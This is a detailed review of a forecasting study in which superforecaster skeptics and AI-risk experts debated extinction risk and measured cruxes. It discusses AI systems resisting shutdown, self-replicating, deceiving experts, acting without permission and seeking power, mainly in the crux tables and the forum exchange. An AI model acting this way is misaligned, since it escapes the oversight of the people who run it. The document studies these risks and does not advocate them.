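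FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, the most FRI would pay for, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Part of the difference came from extra work that FRI gave only to the skeptics. Before the study, they read *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's series of posts arguing that AI could make this century the most important in history, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder.

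Every two weeks each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers might change their forecasts. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long, and left a few unmoderated. Participants also argued on an online forum, where the moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative.

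In one forum exchange, Blake, a skeptic, asked why an AI that wanted humanity gone would hurry, since it would be practically immortal and could sterilise people slowly. A moderator replied that killing people quickly could be rational, because the expansion of the universe shrinks the resources an AI can ever reach every year, and because people who have built one such system might build a rival to it. Flint, another skeptic, answered that nearly all of those resources are away from Earth, so an AI in a rush should leave. Blake doubted that a mind with a superhuman understanding of the world would use it just to gather resources. They responded to each other's points, but none of them could offer an observation that would settle the matter.

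### The forecasts before and after

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptical group, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptical group, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Ratio of the median odds | about 330 | about 210 |

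The median skeptic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to about 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. That group's final median was still more than 160 times the skeptics'.

The means show even less sign of convergence. The skeptics' mean fell, which took it further from the concerned group in relative terms, and the ratio of the odds calculated from the means fell only from about 73 to about 68.

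The groups also came close to overlapping. By the end, the most worried skeptic said 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group said 2.4%. The skeptics' forecasts ranged from 2% down to one in a million, which is a factor of about 20,000 in odds and far larger than the factor between the two groups' medians.

In 2023 FRI deliberately recruited from the two extremes, so the ratio was already about 330 when the study began. The difference between the final ratio of 210 and the XPT's eight is therefore not evidence that talking drove people apart.

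The wording of the question accounts for part of the gap. When FRI asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned median was 32% and the skeptical median was 1%, a difference in odds of about 47 times. Comparing these medians with the final forecasts of existential catastrophe suggests, roughly, that the concerned group thought such a disaster would more likely than not become existential, while the skeptics put the chance at about one in eight. The same kind of calculation gave 25% and 18% for the XPT's two groups, so the two sides in 2023 disagreed more about whether humanity would recover, and they still disagreed widely about whether most people would die.

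Blake forecast 1.5% on this question. The catastrophe would count if it could not have happened without AI developments after 2022. Blake expected AI to become so common over the following 77 years that it would be involved in almost any disaster on that scale, short of an asteroid strike. This complicates the comparison, because forecasts made on that basis include wars and engineered viruses in which AI was only a tool.

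### Why people changed their forecasts

Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, all six changes would have been decreases only one time in 64, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error, which is about what one would expect if increases and decreases were equally likely.

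Three of the six concerned participants said they had changed their forecasts because of policy. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, a more capable model, and regulators and the public were beginning to respond. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a shift in public opinion had made a slowdown in AI research look more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation in the EU and the US. These three reductions total 38 percentage points, out of about 51 for the whole group.

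Of the other three, one gave no reason, and another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. The third had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover", in which AI systems gain control without necessarily killing everyone. That change lowers the forecast without making the person less worried about AI.

So most of the movement on the concerned side seems to have come from the news, though it isn't always possible to separate news from argument. The participant who went from 21% to 18% cited policy and admitted having mostly left regulation out of the original forecast. But several skeptics had been insisting that society would react to dangerous AI, and hearing this repeatedly may have prompted the rethink.

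Rosenberg and colleagues note that concerned participants had often predicted that particular policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet a few then changed them substantially because policymakers were paying attention. People may be poor judges of what will change their minds, or general attention from governments may have mattered more to these participants than any single law.

A comparison group would have helped separate the effect of the study from the effect of news. FRI could have asked 22 similar people for forecasts on 1 April and again on 31 May, without giving them readings or discussions. It could then have attributed any additional change among the participants to the study. Without such a group, news could explain the whole fall from 25% to 20%. News could also have hidden an effect of the discussions. For example, skeptics alarmed by GPT-4 might have raised their forecasts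 more if other skeptics hadn't kept giving them reasons for calm.

### Could each side state the other's case?

A skeptic who cannot say why anyone fears AI has not understood the argument well enough to reject it. To check for this, FRI asked all participants in a final survey to name the three best arguments on each side. It grouped the answers by theme and compared the arguments each side gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view.

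| Argument | Listed by its own side | Listed by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **For lower risk** | | |
| Extinction needs many things to go wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes | Yes |
| The case for danger is mostly theory | Yes | Yes |
| People can learn to control AI in time | Yes | Yes |
| There is too little evidence that AI would want to harm people | Yes | No |
| 2100 is too soon | Yes | No |
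| **For higher risk** | | |
| Survival needs many things to go right | Yes | No |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to something this new | Yes | Yes |
| AI is progressing fast | Yes | Yes |
| AIs with very different goals would all seek resources and resist shutdown | Yes | Yes |
| Making AI do what people intend is hard | Yes | Yes |
| Competition makes developers careless | Yes | Yes |

That is nine matches out of twelve, so it is hard to believe that the skeptics had never taken in the arguments or that the concerned group had never listened to a skeptic. Some individual answers also raised points missing from the grouped lists. Blake wrote one of his answers in the voice of an indignant concerned participant, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

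A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics' version left out the important claim that opened the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. People who hold that view treat disaster as the default and ask what could prevent it, whereas the skeptics assumed survival and asked what could end it. The skeptics may therefore have known their opponents' separate arguments without seeing why, taken together, they led the concerned group to an estimate of 25%.

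Their other answers give some support to this. Skeptics were much more likely than the concerned group to say that one of the best arguments for worry was the need to prepare for terrible outcomes even if they are unlikely. That argument justifies acting on a small probability without showing that the probability is large. The median member of the concerned group thought there was a one in four chance of catastrophe, which is not a remote possibility. The skeptics may have been giving the argument for concern that made most sense to people who thought the risk was low.

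Listing three arguments is also an easy test. Someone can write that alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) is hard without being able to explain what researchers have tried and why it failed. FRI could have set a harder test by having concerned participants read unsigned summaries, some by their own side and some by skeptics, and guess which were which. FRI also didn't give the survey at the start, so nobody knows how much the eight weeks improved anyone's understanding. The skeptics had already debated AI in the XPT, and some may have been able to write the same answers in March.

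FRI asked participants what they thought of the other group in general, but did not directly ask whether that group understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants commented that the other side misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach, but they think it unlikely that misunderstanding is the main reason for the disagreement.

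### How far the study answers the critics

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the critics' explanations "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" is more accurate, and the evidence is stronger against some critics' explanations than others.

The 2023 study counts most against Alexander's suggestion that the arguments were too new to participants. Participants spent eighty hours on the subject, with set reading and specialists to question, which is far more time than anyone could have given to AI during the XPT. However, FRI had picked the skeptics because their estimates were still below 1% after they debated the subject in 2022, so any superforecaster whom the XPT had persuaded that the risk was high would not have qualified. The study therefore shows that more argument has little effect on people who have already heard the case and rejected it.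 A random sample of superforecasters might have moved further. FRI could find out by giving half of such a sample the reading and the calls, and the other half neither.

The extra teaching also went only to the skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues mention that some readers of the XPT results had the opposite worry, that AI experts spent too much time with people who already agreed with them. The concerned group had calls with skeptics and could read their forum posts, but the report describes no reading list or question sessions on the case against AI risk, so the study was a weaker test of this second worry.

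FRI confined the study to AI, which addressed McCluskey's complaint that attention was spread too thin. It addressed the complaint about expertise less fully. FRI calls all 11 members of the concerned group domain experts, but some were generalist researchers, and knowing the arguments about AI safety is different from knowing how to build AI systems. The specialists at the question sessions may have made up for this, though the skeptics had only three hours with them.

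The project included the calls Laird wanted, but not many. There were 35 hours of moderated calls with two participants in each, or about three hours per person, and most of the discussion between the groups still took place in writing on the forum. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute asks whether participants would have changed their views more if they had met in person, worked together for longer, or formed smaller groups with researchers to help them, and the results do not rule this out.

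Open Philanthropy paid for the study, recommended the skeptics' reading, supplied one of the specialists, and recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group, which drew heavily on the effective altruism movement. This makes it harder to claim that the case for concern failed to persuade the skeptics for lack of good advocates, since people who take the risk very seriously had chosen them. But because the group was recruited this way, its 20% is not an estimate of what AI experts in general believe. The median AI expert in the XPT gave extinction a 3% chance.

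The unequal hours are harder to interpret. The concerned group spent less than half as long as the skeptics, yet its median forecast moved more, in both odds and percentage points. If discussion had been changing minds, one might expect the people who put in the most time to move the most, so this result fits the idea that the news was responsible. FRI noticed that the skeptics also tended to meet deadlines and answer emails, and wondered if they were more conscientious. But each side had only 11 people, and one side had extra tasks, so the hours are weak evidence about personality.

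One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that cannot shift a group of smart people with good predictive records is probably not good enough to be an exception. The skeptics had not moved, but the commenter would have thought differently if the superforecasters had all gone up to 1% or 2%. The commenter added that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history.

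This argument has some force, since superforecasters have a record of updating readily on new evidence. It would have more if FRI had not selected the skeptics for their low forecasts. It also applies the other way, since the skeptics had eight weeks to persuade 11 well-informed people, several with good forecasting records, and only one of the 11 gave a reason for updating that was unrelated to policy or takeover.

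There was perhaps little reason to expect more convergence. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but they often came away with a more nuanced view of the problem. Half of the 22 participants in FRI's study moved at least slightly towards the other side, if we count every change except the typing error, regardless of the reason. By that standard they were not unusually resistant to changing their minds, but small changes make little difference to a gap of several hundredfold.

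Many scholars in adversarial collaborations can run an experiment together and see whose prediction fails. No experiment could show the participants in FRI's study what AI would do by 2100, so they could only try to agree on which events by 2030 should change their minds.

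## Measuring which events by 2030 would change each side's mind

If the two sides expect different events by 2030 but would interpret those events in the same way, their forecasts should move closer together as 2030 approaches. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to look for disagreements of this kind, called cruxes, and measured how much each one would matter.

### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

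Participants and FRI staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, FRI picked about 11 of the most promising and quickly turned them into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the resulting 33 questions. FRI worded four other questions more carefully and asked participants to spend about an hour on each. All but one of the 37 questions concern events by 2030.

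Participants gave two numbers for each question: the chance that the event would happen, and the chance of an AI existential catastrophe if it did. FRI did not ask for the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen, because it could calculate that. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they would hold in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux event, then

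P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

In the study's example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28% if that happened. That case accounts for 0.35 × 28 = 9.8 of her 20 percentage points. The other 10.2 points come from the 65% chance that no AI does this, so her forecast in that case must be 10.2 / 0.65, or about 15.7%.

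Some sets of answers are incoherent. For example, someone might put the risk at 0.1%, give an event a 20% chance, and say they would raise their forecast to 1% if it happened. That case alone contributes 0.2%, which is more than their overall forecast, so their calculated forecast for the other case is negative. FRI dropped 13 such observations, about 2% of the total.

### Value of information

The value of information (VOI) of a question is how much its answer should change one person's forecast, on average. The study builds it from the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If *q* is the right probability and someone is still using *p*, their expected loss in score is

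KL(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) log[(1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)]

(KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) VOI is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + [1 − P(C)] × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

For Alice, using base-10 logarithms:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
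| The event happens | 0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80) | 0.00797 |
| The event does not happen | 0.1569 × log(0.1569/0.20) + 0.8431 × log(0.8431/0.80) | 0.00267 |
| VOI | 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 | 0.00453 |
| Largest possible VOI | 0.20 × log(1/0.20) + 0.80 × log(1/0.80) | 0.2173 |
| Percent of maximum | 0.00453 / 0.2173 | 2.08% |

These match the published figures of 0.0045 and 2.08%. Natural logarithms would give a VOI of 0.0104 but the same percentage, since changing the base scales the numerator and denominator equally.

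The maximum is what Alice would gain from learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A question whose answer would move her forecast from 20% to either 28% or 15.7% would give her only about a fiftieth of that. It would still have been among the better questions for the concerned group.

A question has no value of information (VOI) for a person if its answer would not change their forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which holds the study's data and code, gives the example of a skeptic called Eve. She gave a 3% chance of catastrophe and a 15% chance that AI would feature in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks before 2030 and that a breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Even if both happened, her forecast of catastrophe would stay at 3%.

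### Why a skeptic cannot expect to become much more worried

The averaging rule also limits the probability that people can assign to a large rise in their own forecast. Suppose a skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% thinks there is a probability *x* that it will be 1% or more in 2030. Those cases contribute at least *x* × 1% to today's forecast, so *x* can be at most 10%, and it can be that high only if the forecast would fall to zero in every other case. By the same reasoning, the skeptic can assign at most a one in 200 chance to reaching 20%, the concerned group's final median.

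Someone who puts the risk at 25% can lower their forecast much further. They could coherently think there is an almost 80% chance that their forecast will later be 5%, provided that they would otherwise become certain of catastrophe. So if both sides' forecasts are coherent, most of the movement that either side can expect is in the concerned side's forecasts.

During the study, one skeptic who had put the risk at one in 100 million estimated a roughly 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upwards. The skeptic concluded that the forecast must already be too low, raised it tenfold, and later raised it to one in a million.

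For this reason, a low VOI does not show that a skeptic is closed-minded. The maximum possible VOI is about 0.0034 for someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, compared with 0.24 for someone who puts it at 25%. To make the two groups easier to compare, Rosenberg and colleagues also report each VOI as a percentage of that person's maximum.

### What each side expected by 2030

The groups' median forecasts for a selection of the questions were as follows.

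| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% |
| An AI can reliably write over 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% |
| Four peer-reviewed studies show AI models adopting sub-goals that serve almost any aim | 65% | 14% |
| An AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% |
| Developers try to disable an AI that cost over $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 5% |
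| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| The US and China belong to a body that sets AI safety standards | 25% | 15% |
| An AI assembles a complicated model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% |
| An AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% |
| A leading AI model shows it can deceive human experts over a long period | 15% | 5% |
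| An AI solves one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% |
| An AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software without permission | 10% | 2% |
| International agreements halt AI capabilities research for six months | 5% | 3% |
| At least 15% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem | 5% | 5% |

The skeptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did that AI would write long programs reliably and solve a famous mathematical problem, so they did not generally doubt its capabilities. They thought it much less likely that AI would escape control or cause large-scale harm, or that governments would require tests.

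These differences can explain only part of the gap in risk forecasts. If an evaluator did find the dangerous abilities in the table, the median skeptic's forecast would rise to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. The ratio of their odds would fall from about 330 to 33, but the groups would still be very far apart, even after an event that skeptics give a one-in-a-hundred chance.

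### Strong cruxes and worthless ones

The next table covers some of the strongest and weakest questions. In each cell, the concerned group's median comes first and the skeptics' second. At the start of the study, the median forecast of catastrophe was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the skeptics.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Forecast if it happens | VOI, percent of maximum |
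|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 2.43% / 0% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 2.04% / 0.00% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% | 1.51% / 0.01% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
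| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 0.43% / 1.15% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 0% / 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% |
| AI writes five published review articles and five hit apps | 20% / 5% | 21% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% |

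Each median may come from a different person, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with each other. The evaluator question is informative to the concerned group even though the group's median forecast stays at 25%, because some members would raise their forecasts and others would lower them.

Six of the 37 questions had a median VOI of zero in both groups, meaning the answer would make no difference to at least half of each. The most surprising of these was about near-term economic growth, which people often treat as a sign of how powerful AI is becoming. More than half the participants in each group did not see the question as relevant to AI risk. Many thought growth would be weak evidence about AI, and many did not find 4% growth very surprising, since the US economy had grown faster than that in the late 1990s. The only question with a later date asked whether world output would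 jump by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. This question had the highest VOI of any for the concerned group, at 8.93% of the maximum. That group's median forecast was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%.

Some questions probably failed because of their wording. Both sides thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and resist shutdown, a hypothesis known as instrumental convergence. But the question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this had no value for the median participant on either side. One concerned participant, Ume, thought such a demonstration would not be very difficult. Another, Wesley, said the answer would depend so much on who judged it that the forecast was close to meaningless.

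The best questions for one side were mostly of little use to the other. For example, both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance, but it would lower the concerned group's median from 25% to 2% and leave the skeptics' median unchanged. Four of the concerned group's top five questions (counting the ten-minute and one-hour versions of the evaluator question separately) were about alignment or signs that it was failing. The skeptics cared more about lethal technology and AI visibly seeking power, which fits their view that killing everyone is hard and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical.

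### Each side waits for its own peers

The question about 2030 that mattered most to each group's forecast was whether people it already agreed with would change their minds. For the concerned group, these were the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. If three of them said their estimates had halved, the group's median estimate would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their own estimates at all in that case. One of them, Gus, said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so he had no reason to follow them.

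The skeptics gave a 5% chance that by 2030 the median superforecaster from the XPT would put the risk of AI extinction at 5% or more. If that happened, the median skeptic would go up to 1%, still well below the median superforecaster. This is again partly because of the averaging rule, since someone at 0.1% who gives an event a 5% chance cannot coherently go above 2% if it happens. The skeptics' second-best question also depended on what superforecasters would think, this time about whether a technology capable of causing extinction would exist by 2100.

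Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants would simply copy their peers. They think participants more likely saw a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that something surprising had happened, which would probably persuade them too. That is reasonable, but it makes these questions little help in identifying the evidence, because a skeptic who gives this answer expects that some event could be persuasive without saying which one. The answers do show that each side trusts its own side's judgment more, though the concerned group would learn a little from superforecasters changing their minds, while the median skeptic would learn nothing from alignment researchers changing theirs.

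### Value of discrimination and the best shared crux

A question can matter a great deal to one person without bringing two people any closer. To measure that, the study uses the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much the answer should narrow the disagreement between two people, on average. If their forecasts are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is

D(*a*, *b*) = KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*)

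This works out as the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the odds, so it takes account of both. Then

VOD = D now − [*p* × D if C happens + (1 − *p*) × D if C does not happen]

The two people may disagree about how likely the event is, so *p* is the probability that corresponds to the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means they should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative VOD means they should expect to disagree more.

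FRI calculated this for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The best shared crux was whether METR (an organisation, formerly called ARC Evals, that tests AI systems for catastrophic dangers) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". A version of this question was the best crux for 49 pairs. The next best, about AI writing better AI software, came first for only seven.

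The pair in the middle of the ranking, by percentage of disagreement removed, was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Ratio of the odds | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 | about 148 | 0.4928 |
| If the evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | about 199 | 0.696 |
| If not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | about 122 | 0.401 |

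Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, for a compromise of 22.17%. The expected disagreement is 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401, or 0.4664. Rosenberg and colleagues report the reduction as 5.35%. Taking 5.35% off the 22.7-point gap gives their figure of about 21.5 points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a figure closer to 21.7, so resolving the best shared crux would narrow the gap by about one percentage point out of 23 on average.

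If the evaluator finds the abilities, both people become more worried, but Yael moves further, so they end up further apart. They come closer only if the evaluator finds nothing, because Yael becomes less worried. Similarly, most of the expected narrowing between the groups comes from the concerned group becoming less worried after several more years without such a finding.

The expected narrowing of the gap also depends on the two people giving the event different chances. Suppose Blake had agreed with Yael that the chance was 31.5%. Each person's average future forecast would then equal their current one, so the average gap would stay at 22.7 points. On FRI's measure, two people who agree on how likely an event is can never expect its outcome to reduce their disagreement, and may expect it to increase their disagreement. (This follows from the joint convexity of KL divergence.) For a shared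 crux to be useful, the two sides must therefore give the event different chances but at least roughly agree on what each outcome would mean.

Participants did not fully agree about what the METR finding would mean. Xander, from the concerned group, would add ten percentage points to the estimated risk because the finding would suggest dangerous AI was coming sooner. Zoe would be a little less worried, because it would be a good sign if evaluators were able to reveal such behaviour by 2030. Riley could not tell which effect would be larger. Among the skeptics, only James said he did not consider the abilities very dangerous, since an AI might have them only in a weak form and people would respond with better safeguards.

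The question about alignment researchers changing their minds widened disagreement the most. In the middle pair for that question, Riley put the risk of AI extinction at 30% and Claire put it at one in a billion. Claire's forecast would stay the same whatever the researchers concluded. Riley's would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Both forecasters thought the researchers probably would not become less worried, so the pair's disagreement would grow by 10.33% on average.

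FRI also calculated how much each side would learn if the other side were right about the chance of each event. With the concerned group's probabilities, the skeptics' median VOI for the METR question becomes about 120 times larger, and the question rises from eighth to second on the skeptics' list. Skeptics expect to learn little from the METR question because they think the finding is so unlikely, but they would learn a lot if they were wrong about that.

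### Red flags

An event that someone thinks very unlikely has low VOI for them, even if it would greatly change their forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags if they would raise the forecast and green flags if they would lower it.

The event that would most raise the skeptics' forecasts was a pair of AI disasters of increasing size. The first would have to kill at least 10,000 people or cause $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, would have to kill at least 100,000 or cause $10 billion of damage. The median skeptic's forecast of AI extinction would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if this happened by 2030, but the median skeptic gave it only a one-in-400 chance. The possibility therefore accounts for only about 0.003 percentage points of the 0.1% forecast, which makes it almost useless as a crux. The median skeptic's forecast would also rise to at least 1%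 if an AI decided on its own to influence an election and succeeded.

These events would contradict the skeptics' beliefs that AI will not be very dangerous by 2030 and that people will control it well if it shows signs of becoming so. The concerned group already expected trouble, so fewer events would alarm it further. The clearest warning sign for this group was war between major powers, which would raise its median forecast to 40%.

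The concerned group had more green flags, or events that would lower its forecast of the risk. Besides a solution to alignment, one was a language model that never described violence, whatever the prompt, and still performed well at other tasks. That would lower the group's median to 8%. Several participants said the absence of violence mattered less to them than the strong theoretical understanding researchers would need to guarantee it. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, the concerned group's median would fall to 10% and the skeptics' would halve to 0.05%.

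### How far to trust the numbers

With 11 people on each side, a few unusual answers can change a ranking. FRI tested this by drawing thousands of imaginary groups from the real participants, so that some people appeared more than once and others not at all, and ranking the questions again each time.<br>

The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top in almost every sample. The skeptics' best question, about superforecasters changing their minds, ranked above each of the others in about 75% of samples, but the order below their leading questions was mostly noise.

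The answers also changed when people had longer to think. In the ten-minute version of the question about two AI disasters, the concerned group's median risk estimate rose to 37% if the disasters happened. In the one-hour version, the disasters lowered the estimate instead, to 17%, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Answers to a pair of questions about US policy were even less stable. The short version asked whether at least four of twelve policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy would be in place, and the medians were 65% for the concerned group and 15% for the skeptics. The longer version set a harder test, requiring five of the twelve, but the skeptics' median rose to 50% while the concerned group's fell to 36%. News about regulation may explain some of this change, but shifts this large make the ten-minute forecasts hard to rely on heavily.

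Calculating the "if not" forecasts keeps each person's numbers consistent, but it adds another uncertainty because no participant confirmed that they would hold the calculated forecast. This matters most for the METR question, because the expected narrowing comes mainly from the case in which no evaluator finds the abilities. Yael never said that her forecast would be 19.4% in that case. FRI could have shown participants the calculated figure and asked whether they accepted it.

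The conditional questions were also ambiguous. "What is the risk if the US regulates AI?" could refer to the effect of the regulation itself, or to the risk in a world where AI had become worrying enough for Congress to act. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants answered in the second way, so the forecasts are weak evidence of whether a policy would reduce risk. Participants may also have imagined different events. If they were told that an AI had resisted shutdown, a worried person might picture it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic might picture a harmless laboratory result that barely met the definition. They would seem to interpret the same evidence differently when they actually had different evidence in mind.

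More precise wording can only partly solve this. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post about the study found several definitions confusing and thought the conditions in the METR question varied greatly in difficulty. The commenter argued that meeting one of them would be work for a team of human engineers if the model was built to run on specialised hardware.

FRI never asked what participants would think if several events happened together. Suppose each of two events would multiply a skeptic's odds of AI extinction by five. Together they could multiply the odds by 25 if they are separate pieces of evidence, but might multiply them by only about five if the second usually follows from the first. Adding up the single-question results therefore doesn't show how much events by 2030 might reduce the disagreement. Even if a shared crux accounts for only 5% of the disagreement,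 a combination of events could account for much more.

The results are somewhat more hopeful when we consider only the question with the highest VOI for each person. The median of these values was 5.29% of the maximum VOI in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. For a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%, a value near 5.29% could come from an event with a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would fall to about 6% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. But choosing the highest of 37 rough estimates for each person tends to select errors as well as good questions.

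*All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a LessWrong post, raises a more basic problem with comparing people's answers to many conditional questions about the same final outcome. People who disagree often see the world differently and may not break it down into the same events. The post suggests trying out the structure of another person's model with one's own probabilities. FRI's list could show that a question was unimportant to a skeptic, but not how that skeptic would have divided up the problem.

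### Asking experts for better questions

The study may have missed the best cruxes. FRI had been working on a way to find better ones since May 2022, and the 2023 study used some of that project's ideas. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. The interviewers asked each person to forecast the risk of AI extinction by 2100, then to name events that would change that forecast substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. That chance could be conditional on an earlier event, so the answers formed a branching tree.

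FRI turned the interviews into 75 yes-or-no questions with definite criteria for each answer. Eight forecasters estimated the chance of each event and how it would change their view of AI extinction. The report calls all eight superforecasters, although one lacked the official title. McCaslin and colleagues then compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information (VOI) than all ten platform questions. Among questions about 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

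The best question from the interviews was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response to them would be poor. It averaged 6.34% of the maximum VOI. Another, which scored 3.55%, was whether AI systems would take away people's rights or access by 2030, such as by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The best question from the platforms, whether researchers would succeed in aligning superhuman AI, scored only 0.28%. Harm from AI was the subject of 20% of the interview questions, compared with 7% of the platform questions.

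This is good evidence that asking experts directly is better than relying on popular questions from public platforms. But those questions were a weak comparison, because people had chosen them out of interest in the answers, not for what they might reveal about extinction. All eight raters were also relatively skeptical, so a question they find informative might not bring them closer to anyone else, as the 2023 study had found with alignment researchers. The raters were also only predicting how they would change their minds, and FRI can't begin to check those predictions until the 2030 questions resolve.

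McCaslin and colleagues say that the method takes a lot of work, and suggest shorter interviews with fewer questions, and help from language models. They also opened some of the best questions to the public in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting site Metaculus. It pairs the question about human extinction with four of the most informative earlier events, so that anyone can say how each event would change their forecast.

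## Where the two sides differ over the longer run

The best shared question about 2030 would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents in the 2023 study. Rosenberg and colleagues considered two explanations for the rest. The groups might expect different things from AI after 2030, or they might disagree about how the world works and what counts as evidence, which would divide them on many subjects besides AI. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked both groups what they expected AI to have done by 2100 and over the next thousand years.

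### Powerful AI by 2100 and displacement centuries apart

The survey defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and counted it as having arrived once more than 60% of a panel of US economists agreed that it had. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Doubt that powerful AI will arrive therefore doesn't explain the skeptics' low forecasts of catastrophe.

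Participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never", which suggests they saw less than a 50% chance of it ever happening.

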